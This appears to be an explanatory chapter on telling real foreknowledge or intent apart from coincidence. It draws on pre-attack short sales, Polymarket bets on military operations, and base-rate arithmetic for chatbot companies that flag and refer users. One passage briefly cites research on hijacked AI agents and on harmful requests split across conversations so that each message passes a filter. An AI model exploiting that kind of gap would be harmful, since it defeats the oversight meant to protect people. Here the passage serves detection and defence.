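The argument over the New York fund mixed the questions of how rare the trades were and why someone made them. To find out why, an investigator can list the possible reasons, work out what else should be true under each, and find the record that would distinguish between those reasons. As with the counts for the concert hall, it helps to make these predictions before looking at the records.

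| Possible reason for the trades of 2 October | What else should be true | Who holds the deciding record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knew of the attack and bet on a fall | The bet stayed open until after 7 October | The trader's broker |
| A large investor rearranged its holdings for the new quarter | Similar trades took place in other countries' funds | The investor and its broker |
| A shareholder sold a large block through a dealer | The dealer soon returned the borrowed shares | The dealer |
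| A trader was pessimistic about Israeli politics | The trader had made similar bets before | The trader and the broker |

Outsiders have tested some of these predictions. Critics found that funds for Canada, Brazil, Norway, Britain, Denmark and Egypt also had short volumes above 90% that day, Axios reported. A tip about Hamas would not explain short selling in a Norwegian fund. The date fits too, since 2 October was the first trading day of a quarter. 3 April was as well, so the April spike supports both this explanation and the one involving Hamas.

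The fit is imperfect, because the Israeli fund had no spike as large at the start of January or July 2023, or in the previous five Octobers. Some of the critics also had an interest in the matter, because they were short sellers and Mitts had advised the Justice Department during its investigation of short selling, according to Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War*.

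The paper's own lending data favour a block sale. The share of the fund's lendable stock on loan jumped when the trades of 2 October settled, then fell sharply a day later. Jackson and Mitts infer that the short seller was helping existing shareholders to sell, and bought their shares to repay the loan. If they are right, most of what looked like a large bet on a fall was existing shareholders selling their shares.

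The authors reply, correctly, that a shareholder with foreknowledge might also sell. But the quick repayment weakens The Economist's estimate of a $1 million profit, which assumes that the same investor bought the shares back after the attack. It also weakens the authors' claim that the trader gained or saved several million dollars. The fund had fallen by about 17% by 27 October, which is roughly $2 million on $12.3 million.

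A block sale at the start of a quarter is the more likely explanation, but nobody has publicly named the seller, so the reason for the sale is still unknown. Jackson and Mitts could not link any trader to the pattern. They said the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, have access to data that could help. Katanich reported that both regulators declined to confirm or deny that they were investigating.

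### The equivalent records for a chat account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long the police take to reach a certain secondary school, and the next evening asks which of the school's doors stay unlocked after five o'clock. Software flags the account, and a reviewer has to find out why the user asked both questions.

| Possible reason | What else the reviewer might find | Who else could confirm it |
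|---|---|---|
| The user is writing a thriller | Characters, scenes or a draft from before the questions | An editor or a writing group |
| The user looks after the building | Chats about alarms, repairs and staff rotas | The school |
| The user is a worried parent | Questions about a child or a recent break-in | The school or local news |
| A teacher set a safety exercise | Other users asking nearly the same questions | The teacher |
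| The user is planning an attack | A grievance, a date or questions about weapons | Police, family or a gun seller |

The rest of a user's account can explain a flagged message, just as the American Airlines shares in the adviser's portfolio helped explain the United puts. A reviewer who reads only the flagged messages would miss that context. If the user has spent six months asking about boiler repairs at the same school, the question about doors has an obvious explanation.

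An outside event that prompts many people at once, such as a class exercise, a television episode or a widely shared post, is the closest thing to the newsletter. The company is well placed to find such an event because it can search for similar wording across accounts.

Dates matter as much here as they did for the newsletter. A draft chapter that the user uploaded in March is good evidence that a question in April is for a novel. "It's for a novel", typed just after the chatbot has refused to answer, is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to say and the user has a reason to say it. The chatbot could ask why the person wants to know, which is the closest it can get to the SEC's interviews. A detailed answer may give the reviewer something to check, though the question may also warn someone planning harm to be more careful.

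Other organizations hold many of the records that would clear a user. The school can confirm whether he is its caretaker, but an AI company that calls to ask will disclose a private conversation and may make him a suspect at work. The SEC could obtain trading records through its legal powers, and the FBI could send agents to talk to traders. An AI company has no such powers, so it may need to refer an innocent user to the police to get the record that would clear him.

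An innocent record is also usually weaker evidence about a chat than about a trade. The adviser's purchase of American shares counted against foreknowledge because it lost money when the attack came. But someone planning an attack could have a half-finished thriller or a job at the school without losing anything by it. The job may fully explain why a caretaker asks about doors, and the reviewer should then stop treating that question as a sign of a plan. But it doesn't explain a message in which he says he wants to kill the headteacher.

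A reviewer may find no evidence for an innocent explanation only because the user writes his novel in another program or talks about his work with other people. The case notes should therefore list the explanations the reviewer tested, the records the company could not reach, and the user's unconfirmed statements. The company also needs to keep the messages it relied on so that an auditor can later check the reviewer's conclusion.

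## When the pattern was real: bets placed before military strikes

Investigators found ordinary reasons for the airline trades of September 2001, and nobody has publicly named whoever sold shares of the Israeli fund in October 2023. In 2026, prosecutors in the United States and Israel charged several people with using military secrets to bet on coming operations. These 2026 cases are the best available evidence of what real foreknowledge looks like, although the reports on them mention no convictions.

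All the bets were on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts on whether an event will happen. Each contract on the correct outcome pays $1. If "yes" costs 10 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 10%, and a buyer who is right gets back ten times the stake.

Anyone can see the trades on Polymarket, but the traders appear only as wallets (addresses that hold cryptocurrency), and one person can use several.

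### The charges and where they stand

In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he began working on the operation around 8 December 2025, opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and placed about 13 bets. All were "yes" bets on four questions, including whether Maduro would be out of power by 31 January and whether US forces would be in Venezuela by then. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January. Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke staked about $33,034 and made about $409,881 in profit.

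Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026. His lawyers have not conceded that he placed the bets. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, they suggest that he could have relied on public news, and they may argue that the military's rules on such betting were unclear. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reported that they have also pointed out that he never disclosed the operation. The judge, Margaret Garnett, ruled that they cannot use his keeping a nondisclosure agreement as a defence to insider trading, the same article reported.

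The verdict may not settle whether he used what he knew, because three of the five charges could depend on whether his contracts were "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal insider trading law covers. At a hearing in October, a defence lawyer called the bets "gambling, not hedging" and argued that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome. *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth but left the question for the trial. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) also reports that the question was left for the trial. If jurors decide that the contracts were not swaps, they could acquit him on those charges while believing that he bet on a secret, so an acquittal on that ground would not make his account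 a false positive.

The Israeli cases began in February 2026 with the arrests of a reservist and a civilian. Prosecutors said they would charge them with serious security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. Both have since been indicted. In May, prosecutors charged an air force officer, who said in his defence that "everyone in the force" gambled on similar sites. In August, an air force major was under arrest over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen. He was facing a hearing on suspicion of breach of trust, a less serious accusation than the earlier ones, and the article mentions no indictment.

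A second American was under investigation by the summer. NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that US authorities were preparing charges against a service member suspected of making more than $1 million from bets on operations in Iran and Venezuela. They had not charged him by late August. By then, Polymarket had given the authorities information about nearly 100 suspicious wallets. Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026) also covers the referrals. Far fewer than 100 people may be behind those wallets, and a referral does not prove that any of them had secret information.

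*DOJ seeks to limit soldier's defense over Maduro raid bets* (Deese, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court to stop Van Dyke from claiming that betting on military secrets was common among troops. His lawyers apparently hoped to make an argument like the Israeli officer's. Such claims are convenient for a defendant, but they also matter for detection, because if many soldiers gamble on military news, some who know nothing about a particular raid will win. Finding that a winning account belongs to a soldier would then be weaker evidence than it first seems, and an investigator would also have to show that the soldier had access to the plan for that raid.

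### A screen that uses profit to find suspicious profits

Joshua Mitts, who co-wrote the disputed study of short sales before the Hamas attack, has since searched Polymarket for informed trading more generally. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, examined more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market separately, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the next. The score combined five signals:

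- how large the bet was compared with other people's bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's usual bets
- how much profit it made
- how shortly before the event the trader placed it
- how strongly the trader's bets favoured one outcome.

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the abnormal profits at about $143 million.

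A high win rate is partly a result of screening for profit, because only winning bets make a profit. Suppose 1,000 people without any special knowledge each place one bet with a 50% chance of winning. A screen flags everyone who meets at least two of three conditions: the bet was large, it was placed late, and it won. If half of the people meet each condition, independently of the other two, the screen will flag about 500 people, and about 375 of them will be winners, a win rate of 75%.

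Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test to compare their result with chance. In such a test, researchers shuffle part of the data many times to see what results they get without any real connection. In the invented example, they could shuffle the wins among all 1,000 people and rerun the whole screen, including the condition about winning. The shuffled data would also give a win rate of about 75%, so the test would correctly find nothing unusual. But if they kept the same 500 people flagged while shuffling the wins, the flagged group's win rate would be about 50%. The original 75% would then look more than ten standard deviations too high, although the screen itself had produced it.

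Mitts and Ofir report that the traders they flagged had a win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance. In their summary of the paper, they don't explain what they shuffled, so readers can't tell whether the test corrected for the use of profit. The number also depends heavily on the amount of data. If all 210,718 pairs were independent, a win rate 60 standard deviations above chance would be at most about 6.5 percentage points above it. A test can therefore firmly rule out pure chance even when most of the flagged bets are ordinary.

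Even a well-designed test of this kind leaves other explanations open. Some traders are good at reading public news, and people who buy contracts at 65 cents should win about 65% of the time even without inside information.

The totals also suggest that the screen caught many people who had no inside information. It flagged more than four pairs for every wallet in the data, about 63,000 of those pairs lost, and the estimated abnormal profit averages less than $700 per pair. An insider can lose if a commander postpones an operation, but such delays are unlikely to explain tens of thousands of losing bets.

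Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they may have found "unlikely coincidental patterns rather than genuine exploitation of material nonpublic information". They cannot see a trader's whole portfolio, so a profitable bet may have offset a loss elsewhere. Yet they call $143 million almost certainly a lower bound on insider profits, because their screen excludes positions below $500 and cannot detect insiders who deliberately keep their bets small. Those are good reasons to think they missed some insiders, but the total may also include profits made by lucky or skilful traders, so insiders may have made less than $143 million.

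### Long shots that won too often

For *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective selected bets without looking at whether they had won. It counted a bet as a long shot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. It found 66,425 such bets between January 2021 and March 2026.

| Type of market | Long-shot bets that won |
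|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| Political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

If prices are accurate, bets like these should win no more than 35% of the time on average. The military bets won far more often than that, and selecting for profit cannot explain the difference. Their win rate is better evidence than the overall win rate in Mitts and Ofir's screen that some people knew more than the market did.

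But prices can also be wrong when nobody has inside information. The Collective points out that markets underestimated Donald Trump's chances before the 2024 election, so many long-shot bets on him won. Most of those bettors presumably had no inside knowledge.

The number of bets also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of them depend on the same event. If 100 bets each have a 20% chance of winning and concern unrelated events, the chance that at least half will win is practically zero. But if they concern only four possible strikes, with 25 bets on each, at least half will win whenever two or more of the strikes happen, which has about an 18% chance. An analyst who treated these bets as 100 separate tests would think a fairly ordinary result was almost impossible.

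Before the US strike on Iran on 21 June 2025, Polymarket had separate markets on whether a strike would happen by Saturday, by Sunday and by Monday. The Collective counted 19 long-shot bets in these markets, worth $164,292. Winning bets from eight wallets made $1.8 million in total. The strike on Saturday evening settled all three markets, so a trader who had bet on a strike in each would have three wins from one correct guess. Van Dyke's alleged 13 bets overlap in the same way, since they all depended on US action in Venezuela within a few weeks.

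A better test would count strikes as well as bets. The Collective's 52% figure does not show how many separate operations produced the wins, and a few surprises in a busy period could affect it greatly. In the first ten weeks of 2026, bettors put $9 million on political long shots that won, about a quarter of the total since 2021. Those weeks included the Maduro raid and the US-Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February.

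### Why late bets and repeated wins can mislead

The Collective found that winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in most of the hours in the half-day before military markets closed. One would expect this if insiders waited to bet until an operation was certain to go ahead. Mitts and Ofir describe a trader called "Magamyman" who first bet on the February strike 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance. The account made about $553,000.

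However, the Collective counted backwards from the moment Polymarket settled each market, which may explain part of the general pattern. A market on whether a strike will happen usually settles early only if the strike has happened, so anyone who bought "yes" just before an early settlement was bound to win. Settlement can also come some time after the first explosion, so a trader who saw the news quickly and bought before the price rose would look like someone who had known in advance. For the June 2025 case, the Collective avoided this second problem by removing bets made after the strike.

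Another sign of inside knowledge is that a trader holds a winning position until the end. Someone unsure of the outcome may sell when the price rises, while an insider has less reason to. Of the eight wallets with winning long shots in June 2025, four had almost perfect records across those markets and sold very little. But the Collective notes that casual bettors often place an exciting bet and wait for the result. Most lose, and the few who win will look much like insiders.

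Other traders can also copy a suspicious bet within minutes, because trades are public and people have built tools and AI bots that alert users to signs of insider betting. If one officer buys "yes" before a raid and nine strangers copy him, investigators will see ten wallets that made similar bets at nearly the same time, shortly before the raid, and won. Nine of the owners will have known only that somebody else had placed a large bet.

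The order of trades can help identify copycats. A wallet that always buys a few minutes after other large buyers is probably following them, but copying can't explain the first buyer's trade. That buyer may have guessed, and copying can make the guess look like a coordinated operation. An investigator should check whether one public trade could have prompted the others before treating ten accounts as suspects.

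### What nine winning accounts can and cannot prove

Analysts in CBS News' *Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations* (2026) say that high win rates on military bets are likely signs of insider trading. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis company, pointed to nine accounts that had won 98% of their bets. The strength of this evidence depends on the prices they paid and the number of separate events they bet on. Someone who repeatedly pays 98 cents for "no" on unlikely attacks should win about 98% of the time and earn very little, while someone who repeatedly buys "yes" at 20 cents should win only about one time in five.

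Suppose a wallet wins five bets on unrelated strikes, each bought at 20 cents. The chance of doing so by luck is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100. The Collective's data contain 10,944 wallets with at least one long-shot bet. If all of them had made five such bets, three or four would have won all five by luck, so a streak is less surprising when someone finds it by looking for the most extreme accounts. A long run of correct long shots would still justify an investigation, especially if the wins continued after someone had singled out the account.

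A win rate also doesn't identify the accounts' owners. Nine accounts could belong to nine people with access to secrets, to one person who splits his bets among them, or to an insider and his imitators. The trades alone don't show which is true, or whether any owner ever worked for a government.

The evidence that a group of accounts contains insiders can be strong even when the evidence against each account is weak. For example, the Collective found that in markets where an institution such as an army decides the outcome, 18% of the wallets that placed long-shot bets won at least 90% of them, compared with 11% in markets that depend on the general public, mostly elections. The Collective uses the 11% as a baseline because few people can have inside knowledge of how millions will vote.

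If that baseline is fair, about 11 of every 18 near-perfect wallets in the first group would be there without any inside information. Inside knowledge might explain the other seven. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the group contains insiders, but if he picked one of the 18 at random and accused its owner, he would be wrong about 61% of the time. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the comparison is fair only if wallets in the two groups placed similar numbers of bets. A wallet with only one long shot can have a success rate of only 0% or 100%.

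An AI company faces the same problem if it discovers that users who ask a certain combination of questions are more likely than others to be planning violence. This pattern may justify reading their conversations, but it does not show that any one of them has a plan. The company needs evidence about a particular user before it reports that person.

### From a suspicious wallet to a criminal charge

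Prosecutors had that kind of evidence against Van Dyke, if their allegations are right. The table compares it with what an AI company might see when a user seems to be planning an attack.

| Evidence | What prosecutors allege about Van Dyke | What an AI company might see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | He opened the account "Burdensome-Mix" | An email address, payment details or login records, but not always a real name |
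| Access to the secret | He helped to plan and carry out the raid | What the user writes about a job, a building or a weapon |
| Timing | He bet between 27 December and 2 January, and the raid took place on 3 January | The time of each message, and an attack date if the user gives one |
| Money trail | He sent most of the proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account | Payments for its own service, and other purchases only if the user mentions them |
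| Concealment | He asked Polymarket to delete his account and lied about losing access to his email | Deleted chats, new accounts after a ban or questions about avoiding the police |

Investigators have to identify the person behind a wallet before they can check that person's job or travel. The Collective contrasts Polymarket with its rival Kalshi, which requires government-issued identification. Prosecutors say Van Dyke traded under several usernames (Michigan Public, 2026). Outsiders can also struggle to measure a single account's winnings. Mitts and Ofir put the profit of "Burdensome-Mix" at about $485,000, roughly 18% more than prosecutors allege.

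Van Dyke's access to the operation was the strongest evidence that he was not just a lucky stranger. Polymarket has said that it flagged his trading to the authorities, but a trading platform would not normally know who had helped to plan a secret raid, whereas the government could check. If someone with no connection to the operation had placed the same 13 bets, they would have been consistent with a good guess based on the news. The public-information defence matters for the same reason, because showing that Van Dyke knew about the raid does not rule out that he would have placed the same bets without that knowledge, though his role makes that harder to believe.

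Most of the alleged concealment and movement of money came after the raid. Prosecutors say Van Dyke withdrew most of his proceeds on the day of the raid and asked for his account to be deleted on 6 January. By then journalists and social media users were already discussing the unusual trades, so an innocent winner might also have wanted his account deleted. The alleged lie about his email is harder to explain innocently. Prosecutors also say that the new email address he gave his cryptocurrency exchange on 6 January was not in his name, and that he had created it around 14 December, before he placed any of the bets.

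An AI company could observe some forms of concealment, but many people delete chats to keep medical or family matters private. Opening a new account after a ban is a more specific sign, though the user may only want to keep using the chatbot. Asking how to hide a weapon from the police is much stronger evidence of a possible attack than either, because fewer harmless users have a reason to ask.

The comparison with trading is least helpful on timing for a company that wants to prevent an attack, because it can tell whether a bet was "late" or "successful" only after the event. On 2 January, Polymarket could have seen a new account making large, one-sided bets, but it could not have known that they would win the next day. Two of Mitts and Ofir's five signals, profit and the time before the event, would have been unavailable.

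In a leak investigation, the government can also check a suspicious trader against the limited list of people who knew about the planned raid. An AI company has no such list when a man plans on his own to attack his workplace. It may be able to identify him from his account, but it has to work out from his own words, or from people who know him, whether he has a plan at all.

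## Working out how likely a flagged user is to be planning harm

A company that judges a user by his own words needs to know how often such words come from someone with a plan. The answer depends on the base rate and on how well the words separate planners from everyone else. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

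Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a chance of 1 in 10 is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the share of planners who show a sign divided by the share of other users who show it. If half of planners ask a certain question and one in a hundred other users do, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that a user is planning harm unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

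### One billion users and 100 planners

In this invented example, a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 90 users who are planning harm and about 1,000,000 who aren't, so the chance that a flagged user is planning harm is 90 ÷ 1,000,090, or roughly 1 in 11,000.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the flag, the odds that a user is planning harm are about 1 to 10 million. The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 11,000 after the flag, so any one flagged user is almost certainly not planning harm.

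Suppose the company wants at least a 1 in 10 chance that a user is planning harm before it considers telling the police (how high the chance should be is a separate decision). Moving from odds of 1 to 10 million to odds of 1 to 9 requires a total likelihood ratio of about 1.1 million. The detector provides a ratio of 900, so human review must provide 1.1 million ÷ 900, or about 1,200. Reviewers would achieve this if they escalated 81 of the 90 flagged planners and only about 730 of the million flagged harmless people.

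These results assume there are 100 planners, but nobody knows the real number. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 planners and for 10. The detector flags about a million harmless people in each case.

| Planners among one billion users | Planners flagged | Chance that a flagged user is a planner | Total ratio needed for 1 in 10 | Ratio that review must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 120 |
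| 100 | 90 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 in 110,000 | 11 million | 12,000 |

If the base rate is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. Suppose reviewers assume there are 100 planners and estimate that a flagged user has a 1 in 10 chance of being one. If there are actually 1,000 planners, the chance is slightly better than 1 in 2. If there are only 10, it is about 1 in 90. A company that assigns a user a single percentage is therefore claiming more precision than it has.

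Reviewers would also find it hard to reach a ratio of 1,200. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same rule to the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial, and puts their likelihood ratios at about 2 to 6. One widely used tool, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in a Florida county where 17.3% of the defendants studied were later arrested for violence. Its high-risk label was right 47% of the time. With a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent arrests before trial, the label would be right 12% of the time.

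Those tools rely mostly on criminal records. A chat reviewer may be reading a description of the plan itself, so the ratio could be much higher. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate its reviewers' ratio without knowing how many flagged users they clear and how many of those later prove dangerous.

The company can usually increase the likelihood ratio by raising the cut-off and flagging only the users with the highest scores, but it will then miss more of those who are planning harm. Pollanen proves that rescaling the detector's scores without changing the order of users leaves the ratio at each cut-off unchanged, because the same users are still above it.

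### Choosing the population to start from

The chance that a user is a planner, before considering the detector's flag, depends on which group of users the company counts. Suppose one country has 50 million of the billion users and 20 of the 100 planners. If the detector works equally well there, it flags 18 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. A flagged user in that country has a 1 in 2,800 chance of being a planner, compared with 1 in 11,000 for flagged users worldwide.

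Both figures are correct, and the same person belongs to both groups. The national figure is more useful because it uses something the company knows about the user. But a narrower group helps only if the company can estimate its base rate. At the worldwide rate, a town with 10,000 users would be expected to have 0.001 planners. A single past attacker would make the town's rate look a thousand times higher, but would be very weak evidence about the next flagged user who lives there.

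A reviewer of a flagged account should normally start from the odds that a flagged user is planning harm, about 1 to 11,000. Those odds already include the detector's ratio of 900, so the reviewer should not apply it again. The ratio for any further clue should be measured among flagged users. Suppose 60% of planners mention a gun, compared with 1% of all harmless users, a ratio of 60. If the detector searches for guns, perhaps 40% of the harmless users it flags mention one too, so the ratio among flagged users is only 1.5. A mention of a gun then raises the chance that a flagged user is planning harm to about 1 in 7,400. A reviewer who used the ratio of 60 would wrongly put it at 1 in 190.

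The chance that a flagged user is planning harm depends as much on what the harmless users are like as on how many users are planners. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software for detecting when an attacker has taken over an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). When 2% of the cases were real attacks and the rest were ordinary activity, 11.7% of one detector's alerts were correct. When the rest were harmless cases that resembled attacks, only 3.9% were correct. Similarly, a chatbot popular with crime writers would probably produce more false positives than one used mainly for homework, even if both had the same share of planners.

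The same problem can make a system less accurate for some groups of people. Pollanen gives a calculated example in which two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but the police watch one more closely. Harmless people in that group have more entries on their records, so the tool flags 14.8% of them, compared with 1.1% of harmless people in the other group. Its high-risk label is right 11% of the time in the closely watched group and 64% of the time in the other. Chatbot users who live in a war zone may write about weapons and killing every day for reasons unrelated to any plan of harm. A ratio averaged over all users would overstate the evidence against them.

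### When clues can be multiplied

A reviewer who finds several clues can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the clues are independent among users planning harm and also among everyone else. Within each group, users who show one clue must be no more or less likely to show another.

Ten violent messages from one evening are not independent clues. Suppose that 50% of planners and 5% of other users write at least one violent message in a certain period, a ratio of 10. A reviewer who treats the ten messages as independent multiplies ten tens together and gets 10 billion. If the odds that the user is a planner started at 1 to 10 million, this would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

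But someone who writes one such message often writes more in the same mood. Suppose that 60% of planners who write one write ten in total that evening, and so do 40% of other users who write one. Then 30% of all planners and 2% of all other users write ten, so the true ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.02, or 15, and the odds that the user is planning harm are about 1 to 670,000. The first message alone gives a ratio of 10, and the other nine together multiply it by only 1.5.

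Flags in real chats cluster in this way, at least those on the chatbot's replies. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for chatbot replies that might harm a user psychologically, such as claims to have feelings. In a set of long conversations, flags appeared together in one reply and continued into neighbouring replies far more often than independent flags would. The study did not examine whether users were planning violence, but a user's messages on one topic probably cluster too.

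Clustering matters for a rule that OpenAI announced in October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. Three chats that end in different weeks are better evidence of a lasting fixation than three that end within an hour, which may all come from one argument at home.

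Other clues share a source in less obvious ways. Two detectors may react to the same word, and a second reviewer who reads the first reviewer's notes is not giving an independent opinion.

### What a long history can add

When clues are dependent, their combined ratio can also be higher than the product of their separate ratios. Suppose 20% of planners and 2% of other users ask when a certain office is full, and the same percentages write, in another conversation, about hating someone who works there. Each clue has a ratio of 10, so the product is 100. But suppose 15% of planners do both, because they have the same reason for each. Among other users the two are unrelated, so only 0.04% do both. The combined ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.0004, or 375.

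The best argument for looking at a user's whole history is that scoring only single messages would miss danger that builds up across messages or conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe although each message would pass a filter that checks messages one at a time. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that requests that look harmless individually can also add up to something dangerous across separate conversations.

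A long history also gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering one, a user with 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The company should therefore compare heavy users with other heavy users. *Stateful Guardrails* found an extreme form of this problem in an existing test set, where every unsafe session contained three user messages and every safe session contained one, so a program could get a perfect score just by counting messages.

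How messages are spread over time also helps to distinguish between explanations. A single bad mood is less likely to explain violent messages on ten evenings over three months than ten such messages on one evening, so the messages spread over months should have a higher combined ratio. But one would also expect persistence from a novelist who is writing about the same murder for months.

### What 200 referrals can show

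OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter, but it did not give a number of users for comparison. If ChatGPT had, for illustration, a billion users, that would be about one referral for every five million users. So few referrals are consistent with a process that clears nearly everyone it flags, but they don't show that the process is accurate, because a company could also refer 200 people at random.

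If we assume a number of planners, the figure sets limits on how well the process can be working. The table is calculated as if the total were exactly 200 different people.

| Users planning serious harm that quarter (assumed) | Highest possible share of referrals that were right | Highest possible share of planners referred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2% |

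Most of OpenAI's 200 referrals must have been false positives if almost nobody on ChatGPT was planning harm, but if thousands of people were, OpenAI must have missed most of them.

Which row is closest depends partly on what counts as harm. Pollanen notes that 20–30% of American defendants are arrested again for something before trial, but only 2–5% for violence. OpenAI's referrals also seem to cover more than mass attacks. Rijo reports that the company linked to two news reports to support its statement that referrals were "disrupting violent plots". One was about the Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and the other was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Threats against a relative or former partner are much more common than plans for a massacre, so the base rate for everything OpenAI refers may be far higher than in the invented example. OpenAI did not say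 how many referrals concerned threats to particular people rather than broader plots.

A company can't show how often it is right by picking two cases from more than 200. Rijo adds that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. That matters because the base rate and the chance of a useful police response vary between countries.

Counts of attacks do not provide the missing base rate either. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, put major terrorist incidents at one or two every few years. That count leaves out people who gave up their plans or whom police stopped, and it includes attackers who would never have told a chatbot anything. Because attacks are so rare, the count could also rise by chance in a year when referrals had prevented one.

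OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals. Software can recognise a known illegal image by its digital fingerprint, but companies have no stored fingerprint for detecting a plan to attack a workplace.

### The argument over data mining for terrorists

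After 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching large databases of purchases, travel and phone calls for people who behaved like terrorists. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this would fail. Software learns to detect credit card fraud from thousands of known cases a year, but they argued that terrorist attacks are too few and too varied for it to learn from. Software that flagged anything unusual would flag huge numbers of innocent people, and terrorists could avoid being flagged by behaving normally.

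Their second reason was the base rate. A search that wrongly flagged 1% of 300 million Americans would produce three million suspects. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, the security writer Schneier (2007) explicitly compared this with fraud, noting that criminals steal and use about 1% of American credit cards each year. At that base rate, about 90% of the flags from the detector in the invented example would be correct, compared with one in 11,000 when it searches for 100 planners among a billion people.

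Jonas and Harper also described a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the attacks, he searched for people with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including religion and ethnicity. He ended up with 1,200 names, and five of them were hijackers. Nineteen hijackers among 300 million people is about 1 in 16 million, and five among 1,200 is 1 in 240, so the list had a likelihood ratio of about 66,000. Even so, more than 99% of the people on it were not hijackers. Asher also knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so the same method would presumably have done much worse beforehand.

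They recommended starting with known suspects and following their connections. The government had already identified two of the hijackers as suspects before the attacks, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name. In Bayes' rule, an investigator who starts with a specific lead has much higher prior odds than one who starts with the whole country. An AI company that receives a worried call from a user's sister likewise starts with much higher odds than if it were searching among all its users.

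Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied to them in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that a single search for very rare people produces mostly false positives. In his example, a test that is 99.9% accurate is applied to 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, and flags 2,997 of the terrorists along with about 300,000 other people. But he argued that real systems would start with a higher-risk group and screen it in stages, with only people flagged at one stage going on to the next. He also thought that software could learn from more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft and certain money transfers.

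The arithmetic in Taipale's reply is right if each stage adds new evidence. In his example, an equally accurate second test with independent mistakes would leave about 2,994 terrorists and 300 innocent people flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the features that fooled the first test also fooled the second half of the time, about 150,000 innocent people would remain flagged, and 2% of the flags would be right. Taipale also relied on links between group members to recover people whom an earlier stage had missed, which is little help against someone who plans alone.

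The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) took a position between these. The council, which advises the US government, called automatic identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Investigators rarely learn for certain who in a database is a terrorist, so they have little to test their software against. But the council accepted that searching for patterns could help people decide where to look more closely, provided nobody was arrested, searched or denied a right on that result alone. OpenAI's process is similar in that a person reviews what the software flags.

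### What changes when software can read

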